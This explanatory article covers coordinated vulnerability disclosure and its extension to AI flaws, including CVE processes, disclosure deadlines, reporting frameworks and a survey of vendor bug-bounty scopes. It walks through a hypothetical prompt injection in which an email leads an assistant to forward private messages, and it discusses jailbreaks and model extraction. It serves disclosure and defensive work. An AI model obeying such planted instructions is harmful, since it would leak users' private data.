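# Vulnerability disclosure norms for AI systems and the barometers that track them

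## How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a security flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publishing it after a fix or a deadline. A vulnerability is a condition or behaviour of software that lets someone break its security policy, including any unwritten parts of that policy. The practice developed for ordinary software such as browsers, operating systems and the open-source libraries inside them. It now also has to cover AI products and the flaws that AI systems find in other people's code.

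Publishing a flaw alerts the software's operators and potential attackers at the same time. A flaw kept secret does no harm until an attacker also finds it, and outsiders usually can't tell whether that has happened. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, is a standard description of coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC treats disclosure as a "wicked problem" with no optimal formula. The people involved keep asking what to do about what they know and who else needs to know it, until no further action is needed and there is nobody left to tell.

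CERT/CC lists five roles. The finder discovers the flaw and the reporter tells the vendor; they are often the same person or company. The vendor makes or maintains the product. In open source, that means the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The deployer, or downstream user, has to install the fix. A coordinator such as CERT/CC steps in when a vendor doesn't answer, when the reporter and vendor disagree, or when one flaw affects many vendors.

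The parties to a disclosure want different things. A finder wants the bug fixed and usually wants to publish the work, for credit or to help others learn from it. A vendor wants time to write and test a patch, and would rather avoid bad press. Downstream users want an update that doesn't break anything and enough detail to judge how quickly they need to act. The coordinator wants everyone to act on the same schedule, which gets harder with each added party because any of them could leak the details.

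### One bug, from March to August

Suppose two volunteers maintain a small open-source library that reads image files, and a photo site and a printer manufacturer have built it into their products. On 2 March 2026, a researcher feeds the library thousands of deliberately damaged images, and one causes the library to write data past the end of the memory it has set aside. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use one to take control of the machine.

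On 4 March the researcher sends the maintainers a private report with the affected version, the damaged image and a suggested patch. In the report, the researcher also sets a ninety-day disclosure window and commits to publishing when it ends on 2 June, whether or not a fix exists.

A maintainer acknowledges the report on 9 March and reproduces the crash on 16 March. Many reports fail at this point. CERT/CC warns that some leave out what the vendor needs to reproduce the problem, and others describe bugs that the vendor already knows about or is fixing.

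The maintainers then rate the bug's severity using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. The questions include whether the attacker can strike over a network, whether the attack needs a password, and whether the victim has to do something first, such as opening a file. The image bug scores 8.8, or "high". If nobody had to open the image, it would score 9.8, or "critical". The score reflects how bad and how easy an attack would be, but not whether anyone is planning one.

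The fix takes about a month, partly because the researcher tests the first version and finds that it misses a second route to the same overflow. Project Zero (2019), Google's vulnerability research team, reports several such incomplete patches in its own work. The maintainers have a complete patch by 14 April but keep it out of the project's public code for now, because anyone who reads a security patch can work out the vulnerability it fixes.

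On 15 April the maintainers ask for an identifier, so that everyone can refer to the bug by the same number. On 20 April, day 47, they release the repaired version with an advisory that lists the affected versions, the version that fixes the flaw and what users can do in the meantime. The researcher withholds the damaged image and the full technical account for another 30 days, until 20 May, day 77. The intervals follow a worked example in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which the team applied from 2021 until November 2026. If the maintainers had not produced a fix by 2 June, the researcher would have published anyway.

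Users still have to install the fix. The photo site updates within two days. The printer manufacturer ships new firmware in August, and some owners never install it. Public records will show the bug as fixed on 20 April, even though printers without the new firmware remain open to attack.

### Identifiers, scores and lists

The maintainers asked for a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a unique number that identifies the public record of one known vulnerability. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these numbers within an agreed scope. The Apache Software Foundation, for instance, handles flaws in its own open-source projects. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, a CNA gets the first chance to number flaws in its scope, and ideally publishes the record as part of the first public announcement. Disputes go up to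 MITRE, the non-profit corporation that manages the system, according to Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024).

Open-source maintainers can also publish a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each advisory has its own identifier and sometimes a CVE number. For example, an overflow bug in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, is listed as both CVE-2026-15165 and GHSA-3q2h-7599-7r76. Anthropic, the AI company whose models found the bug, gives it a third identifier. Adding the total number of CVE records to the total number of GitHub advisories would therefore count this bug twice.

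The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, adds a severity score, a standard product code and a code for the type of weakness to CVE records. Companies that scan their computers for known vulnerabilities rely heavily on these additions, but NIST now makes them for fewer records. Since 15 April 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), NIST has concentrated its full analysis on flaws that attackers already use, flaws affecting US federal systems, and flaws in software that an executive order classes as critical. It also no longer routinely supplies its own severity score where the CNA has given one (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST (2026) admitted that it could not clear a backlog that had been growing since early 2024, and it moved unprocessed records from before March 2026 into a category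 named "Not Scheduled". The record for the image library, published five days after the new rule took effect, would carry any score its CNA gave it and quite possibly nothing more.

That could change if someone used it in an attack. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used, and NIST has always analysed those first.

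### Secrecy, full disclosure and the ninety days

In the early years of computer networks, people who found security flaws reported them privately to the vendor and hoped for a fix. CERT, founded in 1988, became a clearing house that checked reports, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix existed, according to a 2001 account on the Information Security News mailing list. Vendors had little reason to hurry. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (2007) that this was because a flaw costs users far more than it costs the seller. He wrote that companies ignored private reports, dismissed vague public ones as "theoretical", and sometimes threatened the finder with legal action. He said they started fixing flaws only after someone published the complete details.

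Full disclosure means publishing all the details at once, typically with working attack code and sometimes with no warning to the vendor. A technical write-up helps attackers much more than home users, though supporters say full disclosure lets users defend themselves immediately and shames the vendor into acting. Vendor secrecy works only if nobody else finds the bug and the vendor fixes it without pressure. Coordinated disclosure tells the vendor privately first, which gives it time to fix the bug before the details are published. Schneier accepted this as a good idea, provided the threat of publication stays real.

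Software companies and some researchers first promoted the compromise as "responsible disclosure", and some vendors then used the term to justify delays. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), Google complained that fixes sometimes took years while other people rediscovered the same bugs, and proposed a 60-day upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. Commenters objected, as people still do, that operating systems need testing on many configurations and that some critical infrastructure must be recertified after every change.

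Project Zero settled on a 90-day deadline, which Google (2015) extended to all its researchers in February 2015. Google described the deadline as "middle-of-the-road" and did not derive it from a calculation. At the time, CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys bug reports, 120. Google had some evidence that vendors could meet the deadline: of the 154 Project Zero bugs they had fixed by then, 85% were fixed within 90 days, and the share rose to 95% for bugs filed and fixed since October 2014. Google also added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled, and invited other researchers to copy the policy word for word.

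Deadlines seem to have worked. For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors choose the date, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. (Project Zero reserves the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for that older arrangement. CERT/CC uses it more broadly.) By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 vulnerabilities under its 90-day rule, of which 95 had gone public without a patch, a success rate of 95.5%. However, this figure comes from the team that sets the deadline, and the team acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines. A little-known researcher who sets the same 90-day deadline may wait longer for a fix.

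A finder also needs to know where to send a report and whether the organisation might respond with legal threats. A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organisation's published set of rules for receiving reports; US civilian agencies must have one, as Cattell and colleagues note. A bug bounty also pays for reports. CERT/CC counts a bounty as a sign that a vendor takes the work seriously, according to HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Given the threats that Schneier described, an independent finder may care more about that promise than about a bounty.

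### Flaws in AI, and flaws that AI finds

The same rules now apply to two different situations, and Anthropic has a separate document for each. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is for outsiders who find problems with the company's own systems. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Claude models find in other people's software.

Some flaws in AI systems also occur in other software, such as a security hole in the website around a chatbot. Others, such as prompt injections and jailbreaks, are specific to AI. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, and the system follows it as an instruction. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Under MITRE's definition, a vulnerability has to damage the confidentiality, integrity or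 availability of a component. Cattell and colleagues argue that this excludes much of what people need to report about a model, including bias, so they prefer the broader word "flaw". In this sense, a flaw is any unwanted behaviour of an AI system that someone may need to report, whether or not it breaks a security rule.

When an AI finds a flaw, the flaw is usually ordinary. If a model rather than a researcher had damaged those images in March, the maintainers would have gone through the same steps. The two situations can also overlap, as when a model finds a memory bug in PyTorch, a library for building AI systems.

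AI finders now drive most of the changes to disclosure rules, because the 90-day window was set when vulnerabilities were found and fixed more slowly. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year. She writes that attackers with language models can also work out an attack from a patch almost at once, which removes the reason for withholding details for 30 days after a fix. Project Zero dropped that delay on 13 November 2026, and will cut the disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic announced shorter windows on 16 November 2026. It explained in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it could no longer assume that fixes move at human speed or that a second finder is unlikely to turn up the same bug.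 Neither announcement estimates how often a second finder does so, although the length of the window depends on that rate more than on anything else.

AI finders are also the subject of most new trackers, partly because their output is easy to count. A vulnerability in a software library has a project name, a patch and often a CVE number, while a jailbreak may have none of these. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues listed just two CVE records that MITRE recognised as machine-learning cases.

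### Disclosure barometers

A disclosure barometer is any public tracker that repeats the same counts of reported, fixed or exploited flaws over time. Some finders publish their own counts, as Anthropic does with a dashboard of flaws its models have found. Other barometers take their counts from public records (CVE entries, the NVD and CISA's catalogue). A survey of policies fits the definition least well because it counts rules instead of flaws, and it becomes a barometer only when someone repeats it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws.

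The image bug would enter these trackers at different times, if at all. A finder's ledger could count it from 4 March, the day of the private report. A count of public records could not include it before 20 April, and CISA's catalogue would list it only after an attack. A survey of policies would never include it, though the researcher might have consulted one in March to find where to send the report.

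## Why a flaw in a model is harder to report than a software bug

The image-library bug was easy to report. The damaged image crashed the program every time, writing past the end of allocated memory broke a security rule, two maintainers were responsible for the code, a patch could fix it, and the advisory could list the affected versions. Coordinated disclosure assumes these five conditions. Some flaws in AI systems meet all of them and others almost none, depending mostly on where in the system the flaw is.

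### Four groups of AI flaws

Many flaws in AI products are ordinary bugs. If a chatbot's website lets one customer open another customer's account, the company can handle the report as any web company would.

Other flaws lie in the files and frameworks that developers use to build and run models. Cattell and colleagues cite CVE records for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, three widely used libraries. A model file can also be dangerous, because some formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, introduced Safetensors as a safer format for storing them. These files and frameworks have maintainers and version numbers, but a warning about a flaw also has to reach everyone who has copied the model or built on it.

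Prompt injection affects assistants and agents (AI systems that take actions such as sending email or editing files). The harm depends on what the system can access. Cattell and colleagues point out that an attack on a basic chatbot may do little damage, while a chatbot with access to a user's email or calendar needs protection. If an incoming email causes an assistant to forward the user's private messages, the user loses confidentiality just as if someone had stolen their password.

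The last group concerns the model's own behaviour: jailbreaks, leaked training data, false output, and model extraction, which means rebuilding all or part of a private model from its answers. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data. They told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing. The unwanted output came from what the model had learned, not from any single line of code.

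| Group | Reproduces? | Breaks a stated rule? | One owner? | Fix exists? | Versions known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug in an AI product | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | To the company, often not to users |
| Flaw in a model file or framework | Usually | Yes | Yes, though many others reuse the code | Yes, but old copies remain | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Some of the time | Yes, if it exposes data or triggers an unauthorised action | Often split between model developer and product builder | Partly | Depends on the model, the product and its permissions |
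| Model behaviour | Some of the time | Depends on what the developer promised | Yes for one model, but rivals may share the flaw | Partly, through retraining or filters | Often not |

### An attack that works 14 times in 200

Suppose a researcher finds an email that sometimes makes an assistant forward private messages. In 200 tries, each in a new conversation with the same settings, the attack succeeds 14 times, or 7%. With only 200 tries, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 11% (the 95% confidence interval).

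A company that checks the report by running the attack once has a 93% chance of seeing it fail. With ten tries, it would miss the flaw about half the time, and it would need 42 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An employee who is used to crash reports might try three times and close the case as impossible to reproduce.

The company changes the assistant and repeats the test. The attack now succeeds 3 times in 200, or 1.5%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 4%. The change very probably helped, because if it had made no difference, a gap this wide would appear by chance in only about one in a hundred comparisons. It is less clear that the flaw is fixed. An attacker has about even odds of succeeding within 10 tries at a 7% success rate, and within 46 tries at 1.5%. The lower rate could be enough protection against someone who gets only one attempt on one target. But a criminal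 who sends the email to 10,000 users would still get messages from about 150 of them, down from 700.

So "fixed" has to mean a success rate below some threshold, preferably one that the company chooses before the retest. If the threshold is 2%, three successes in 200 tries aren't enough to show that the attack is fixed, because the confidence interval extends to about 4%. If the rate stayed at 1.5% over 3,000 tries (45 successes), the interval would end at about 2%. But the result would apply only to the wording in the report. An attacker can reword the email, and the new version may work much more often, so the company also needs to test variants that it didn't use to develop the fix.

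A useful report on this flaw would therefore contain:

- the model's name and version, the product or interface through which the researcher reached it, the settings and the date;
- the data and tools that the assistant could use;
- the full text of the attack, for the recipient to keep private;
- the number of tries and successes, and the test for what counted as a success;
- the number of other wordings that the researcher tried first.

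A researcher can easily leave out of a report how many wordings of a prompt they tried. If they try fifty and report the most successful, they will tend to overstate how often it works, because its measured success rate is partly luck. When the company retests that wording after a fix, the rate may then drop even if the fix did nothing.

Test conditions also matter. *Securing AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that attacks on machine learning tend to ignore practical obstacles such as getting access to the system, changing light, noisy data and backup sensors. It concludes that people who disclose these flaws should try harder to supply working exploits. A demonstration against the real product would answer some doubts about whether an attack works in practice, but it would also give attackers more to steal.

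The version and date are often the hardest details to pin down. Companies run most consumer models on their own servers, and users can't see when a model changes. Once the company has changed it, nobody outside can reproduce the original result. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version the finder used and how the finder accessed it. Claude, for instance, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

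### Rules, owners and fixes

A precise success rate doesn't help if people disagree about whether the behaviour is wrong. Some outputs are unacceptable even once, but users expect a spam filter to miss some messages. Cattell and colleagues argue that a report of one missed message has little value, and that even thousands of misses may only require an update to the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter.

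Bias in a model is harder to judge than a software bug. Cattell and colleagues imagine a developer who claims a model is free of demographic bias, and an independent auditor who agrees. Someone later finds bias against a group the auditor never examined. Members of that group need to know, and the developer should get a chance to correct the problem. But the complaint could rest on a skewed sample, and outsiders may be unable to tell. The developer has the complete performance data, so it could also reject a sound complaint on statistical grounds that nobody else can check.

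Sometimes there is no obvious company to tell. The CERT Coordination Center's (CERT/CC) *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes one such case, VU#425163, which concerned adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them. The weakness affected every classifier trained by gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC could have contacted the researchers who described the method, but they hadn't deployed the affected products and couldn't fix them by publishing another paper. The developers of those products could act, but CERT/CC had no easy way to find out who they were or which products contained such a model.

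Security and machine-learning researchers also have different habits for disclosing flaws. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) says the consensus in security is to tell the vendor first. It warns of a conflict if someone discovers a weakness in a machine-learning algorithm, posts a paper and obtains a CVE number overnight. The makers of a widely used product could then learn of the flaw when everyone else does.

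When a company does accept responsibility for a flaw, it may have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its purpose. Sometimes a smaller change is enough. When researchers showed they could copy a model in a Proofpoint email-security product, the remedy was to limit the information the product's interface gave out.

People disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who work at the AI-safety organisations MATS and FAR.AI, report Google's position that such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims could be true, since a company can block the known attacks quickly and still spend years making the model resist new ones. A disclosure window that ends when the known attacks are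 blocked will leave that longer work unfinished.

The usual reason for a private period is also weaker when a flaw has no complete fix. At a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), one participant suggested that more secrecy might be better for society when nobody can patch a flaw. Another said that users should know about inherent weaknesses so that they can protect themselves. The second argument is stronger when users can act on the warning. The owner of the email assistant could withdraw its access to private messages knowing only that the risk exists, without seeing the text of the attack.

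### The case for keeping one process

Some security specialists see no need for a separate process. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe an "outcome-oriented" view in which the technical cause matters less than whether the attack violates a security property. They compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that sends unauthorized commands to a database. Under this view, either one is a vulnerability if it exposes private data. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, likewise proposes applying existing disclosure policies to machine learning.

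Handling AI flaws through the existing disclosure process has practical advantages. Companies already have security teams that receive reports, and coordinators already know how to run an embargo. New channels would add to the places a finder has to search. The existing process seems right for ordinary bugs, framework flaws and the email assistant. The assistant's owner lost private data, which fits the current definition of a vulnerability, though the process needs better evidence about success rates and versions.

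Harmful model behaviour fits the usual definition of a security vulnerability less well than a software bug does. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon could endanger many people without exposing anyone's data or taking a system offline, and a biased hiring model can work exactly as its software specifies. A company could send both problems to a separate safety team and keep its security process unchanged. Many companies already make a similar distinction in their policies, which accept reports of flaws that violate a security goal far more often than reports of jailbreaks. Anyone whose report is excluded needs another route, with its own rules for what counts as a flaw and who can challenge a refusal.

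### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose such a route and call it Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They formally define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so the process begins with the vendor publishing an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The vendor states the model's purpose and gives measurable targets under "intent". One of their examples is a malware detector with a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 for each customer with more than 100 devices. The vendor uses "scope" to list known problems that it can't or won't fix within a year, such as a language model's lack of protection against prompt injection.

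The card should cover the whole product where possible. A language model may be able to produce hate speech that the product's filter blocks. The model's card would disclose that capability, and the product's card would state that users won't see hate speech. A finder who got hate speech through the filter would have a valid report about the product.

To report a flaw, the finder submits inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced, and explains how they contradict the card. One input-output pair is enough to start. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the intent. It can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds. In ordinary disclosure, a finder can do little except publish if the vendor rejects the report. Under this process, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which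 may examine confidential company data and can recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection.

Once the vendor or panel accepts a flaw, an automated system reruns the samples from time to time, because the problem may return in a later version of the model. The vendor can also add the samples to its own tests. For the email assistant, a promise in the company's card to keep the success rate below 2% would settle much of the earlier argument. The original 7% would violate that promise, and 3 successes in 200 would not yet prove that the company had kept it.

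However, the vendor writes the card and could avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues contrast the detailed card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for an early Mistral model meant as a base for other developers to adapt. To limit the problem, they propose a "common use" clause, which would bring a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the vendor never listed it. They leave open how many people are enough. Their panel would also rely on vendors to accept its decisions voluntarily.

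A trial planned for DEF CON 32, a hacker conference, was to include model cards, statistical reports and independent adjudicators. Two years later, Longpre and colleagues wrote that the event showed structured outside evaluation is feasible at scale. The event is weaker evidence about disputes in ordinary business, because vendors who join a public exercise have already agreed to listen.

### Shared reports and FLARE-AI

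*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many co-authors, focuses more on the people who find flaws and where their reports go. Two co-authors work for the bug-bounty company HackerOne. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets summarise the paper's main proposals as standard flaw reports, clear rules of engagement with safe harbour, and a central hub that collects reports and shares them among organisations.

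Safe harbour, or legal protection for researchers, is particularly useful for flaws that appear only some of the time, because researchers must repeat an attack to measure how often it succeeds. Cohen and Sherrets warn that companies' terms of service often forbid "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of such terms can deter researchers. A script that runs the same attack 200 times could fall under that ban. Without legal protection, a careful researcher may submit a single screenshot instead of the success rate the company needs.

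*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a version of the hub in which each report has tags and organisations subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta could follow the "Llama 3.3" tag, for example, and a government agency could follow reports about cybersecurity. Bugcrowd, another bounty company, welcomed the hub as an extension of coordinated disclosure. Both bounty companies stand to gain from more reporting programmes, so their support is weak evidence that AI developers would join.

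Longpre and colleagues then built FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, after reviewing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems belonged to AI developers, security agencies and public incident databases. Three accepted anonymous reports, nine had some process for making reports public and eight coordinated with other organisations. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest 53. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or planned to, although people who receive reports called this critical for deciding what to handle first. The reviewers also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both.

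A finder using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing evidence of such material can be illegal, so a "yes" to the third question ends the normal process and the finder is directed to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine whether the form treats the case as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions follow.

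The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory, a compromise between researchers, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted detail. The compulsory fields include the affected system, a description and the type of impact. Finders can add steps to reproduce the flaw, a session number so the developer can look up the logs, evidence files, and their plans for publication. The form has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, because a slightly misleading answer may barely hurt one person but still do damage across millions of conversations. Statistical measurements are optional, so a finder can submit the email-assistant flaw without saying that it worked 14 times in 200, the detail its recipient would most need.

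The finished report is a file that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download it without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Tagging a model adds its developer and other relevant recipients to the list. FLARE-AI can also convert the report into the formats that CERT/CC, CISA and the AI Vulnerability Database use.

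A common format won't make the contents of reports consistent. Longpre and colleagues publish a sample report about extracting part of a model. Its system field contains GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to the description, the researchers took an entire layer from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A recipient would have to ask which models the flaw affects. Security researchers who tested the tool also noted that many reports could describe the same attack with small changes of wording. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, because an exact-match search would miss the duplicates. Anyone counting AI flaws would face the same difficulty, since neither the model nor the wording reliably shows whether two reports describe the same flaw.

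FLARE-AI is also voluntary, and it has not been shown to produce more reports or faster responses. Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research, along with the flaws that spread when developers adapt someone else's model or build on the same training data.

### One flaw in several companies' models

Five companies that receive the same report may not act together, because each may judge the flaw differently and want a different publication date. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) turns a formal description of this problem, developed by CERT/CC's researchers, into a protocol for disclosure among many parties. The protocol builds on an earlier state-based model by Householder and Jonathan Spring (CERT Coordination Center, *Acknowledgements*).

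Vultron tracks each participant's handling of the report, the embargo they share, and the state of the case. Each participant has its own record of the report, which moves from received to valid or invalid, then to accepted or deferred, and eventually to closed. The embargo is an agreement to keep the details private, which participants can propose, activate, revise and end. The state of the case consists of six facts: whether the vendor knows of the flaw, whether a fix is ready, whether users have the fix, whether the public knows of the flaw, whether an exploit is public, and whether anyone has seen attacks. The first three facts allow only four stages, because a fix can't be ready before the vendor knows of the flaw, and users can't have the fix before it is ready. The other three can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations and 4 × 8 = 32 possible states.

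Suppose a jailbreak works on models from companies A, B and C. A has accepted the report and deployed a filter, B has the report but considers it invalid, and C hasn't received it. If A publishes now, it will expose C's model before C can respond. A coordinator using Vultron would see that C still needs the report and that B's objection needs an answer. If someone posts the jailbreak online first, the embargo no longer serves a purpose and the participants should end it.

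The disclosure model fits an ordinary patch better than a partial fix, because it treats "fix ready" as either true or false. A's filter may have cut the attack's success rate from 7% to 1.5%, and B and C might require different rates before they call their own fixes ready. The three companies would need to agree on a test and a threshold, or else publish on a fixed date whatever their results. If C had released an open-weight model, it could publish a safer version but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

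CERT/CC has worked on AI cases for years, with uneven results. In 2019 it issued a vulnerability note after the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector. Unlike the gradient-descent problem, this flaw involved one product and one vendor, but it still never received a CVE number. FLARE-AI reports can now enter VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists from CERT/CC and a dedicated AI security response team review each report and, if it warrants action, contact the affected companies. They can also look for the same weakness in products the finder never tested.

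A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn all of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require non-disclosure agreements, which don't clearly allow a participant to warn a second company about a flaw that affects both. Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks does allow it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same exception in every such agreement, and eventually an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at once. Until then, a researcher may need to contact the other developers before signing an agreement with the first.

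## Which AI flaws companies agree to receive

Before reporting a flaw, a finder has to check whether the company accepts reports of that kind. Disclosure policies and bug bounties usually list which kinds of flaw are "in scope", meaning the company will consider them, and which are not. Piao and colleagues compared these lists across 264 AI vendors in a 2026 USENIX Security conference paper. Their data end in August 2025, and some of the largest companies have changed their programmes since then.

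### A survey of 264 vendors

The researchers took their vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research company. They used nine categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data-science platforms, and left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they looked for a security.txt file (a short file on a website listing where to send security reports), searched three bounty platforms and the web, and checked the company's own site. They found 168 policy documents. They found no reporting channel for the other 96 of the 264 vendors (36%).

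Of the 264 vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, and 8% offered only a contact address. Among model providers, 8% lacked a reporting channel, the lowest share of any vendor type, compared with 68% of data-science platforms. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws or risks in their policies.

Piao and colleagues then extracted 140 mentions of specific AI flaws from those 48 policies and recorded whether the vendor placed each flaw in or out of scope.

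| Type of flaw | Mentions | In scope | Share of mentions in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false output) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

These percentages are shares of mentions, not of all vendors. The three vendors that accepted jailbreaks make up 27% of the mentions but only about 1% of the sample. The counts are so small that one company changing its policy would move the jailbreak figure by nine percentage points. For hallucination, the paper's introduction gives 17%, but its counts (one of seven) come to 14%.

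Vendors accepted flaws much more often when they described them by their consequences. They accepted 29 of 32 mentions (91%) of flaws such as one customer reading another's data or an AI system taking an unauthorised action. The email attack in the previous section could equally be described by its consequence or as "prompt injection", so a finder would do well to begin the report with the stolen messages and explain the technique afterwards.

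The most common reason vendors gave for excluding a flaw was that it had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors). Seven said the behaviour was expected, five said it could not be reproduced reliably, four accepted it as a low risk, and two said they could not patch it. Google said it rejects jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. The first reason is sound when a jailbreak produces rude language, but not when it produces instructions that help the user hurt someone else.

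Only 33 bounty programmes published what they paid for AI flaws. Twenty used the same pay scale for AI flaws as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe ordinary flaw.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

The study sorts the vendors into three profiles. One consists of 46 "proactive" vendors that tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, add AI products or flaw types to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, which then included OpenAI, accept AI reports only through a separate channel that pays nothing.

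The 115 "silent" vendors have a way to receive reports but have not updated their policies for AI. Of these, 49 use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms let a finder select an AI category although the vendor has not said whether it accepts such reports. A silent vendor may still accept them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did not mention AI flaws in its policy, but it had patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code.

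Only seven of the 103 "restrictive" vendors explicitly reject AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many of them may be young companies that haven't set one up, so "restrictive" is a misleading name for most of the group. The counts also don't quite match, because 46 proactive vendors and seven that reject AI reports make 53, five more than the 48 said to mention AI.

Vendors that mentioned AI generally had fuller policies. About two-thirds of their policies (67%) included safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% included a commitment on response or handling, compared with 31%. The difference probably reflects the maturity of the vendors' security teams more than anything about AI.

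### Behind the research and the incidents

To see when companies began to address AI flaws, Piao and colleagues collected old versions of the 48 vendors' policies from the Internet Archive and from bounty platforms' change logs. They found 205 AI-related changes, the earliest in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Asana, which makes work-management software, accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020, which is surprisingly early, though the paper gives the month as both March and June. Most changes came much later. Seven companies updated their policies in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024.

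The researchers compared this history with 260 papers from four security conferences and with 320 incidents involving vendors in the sample, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Policies generally changed after both the research and the incidents. In 2006, academics were already asking whether machine learning could be secure, and they published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of model extraction until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies reacted faster to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely known after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

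The comparison records when each company's policy first mentioned a flaw. A company whose policy mentioned it late may already have accepted reports under its general rules, or handled the flaw through internal testing. The wording still matters because finders rely on it when deciding whether to spend a week on a report.

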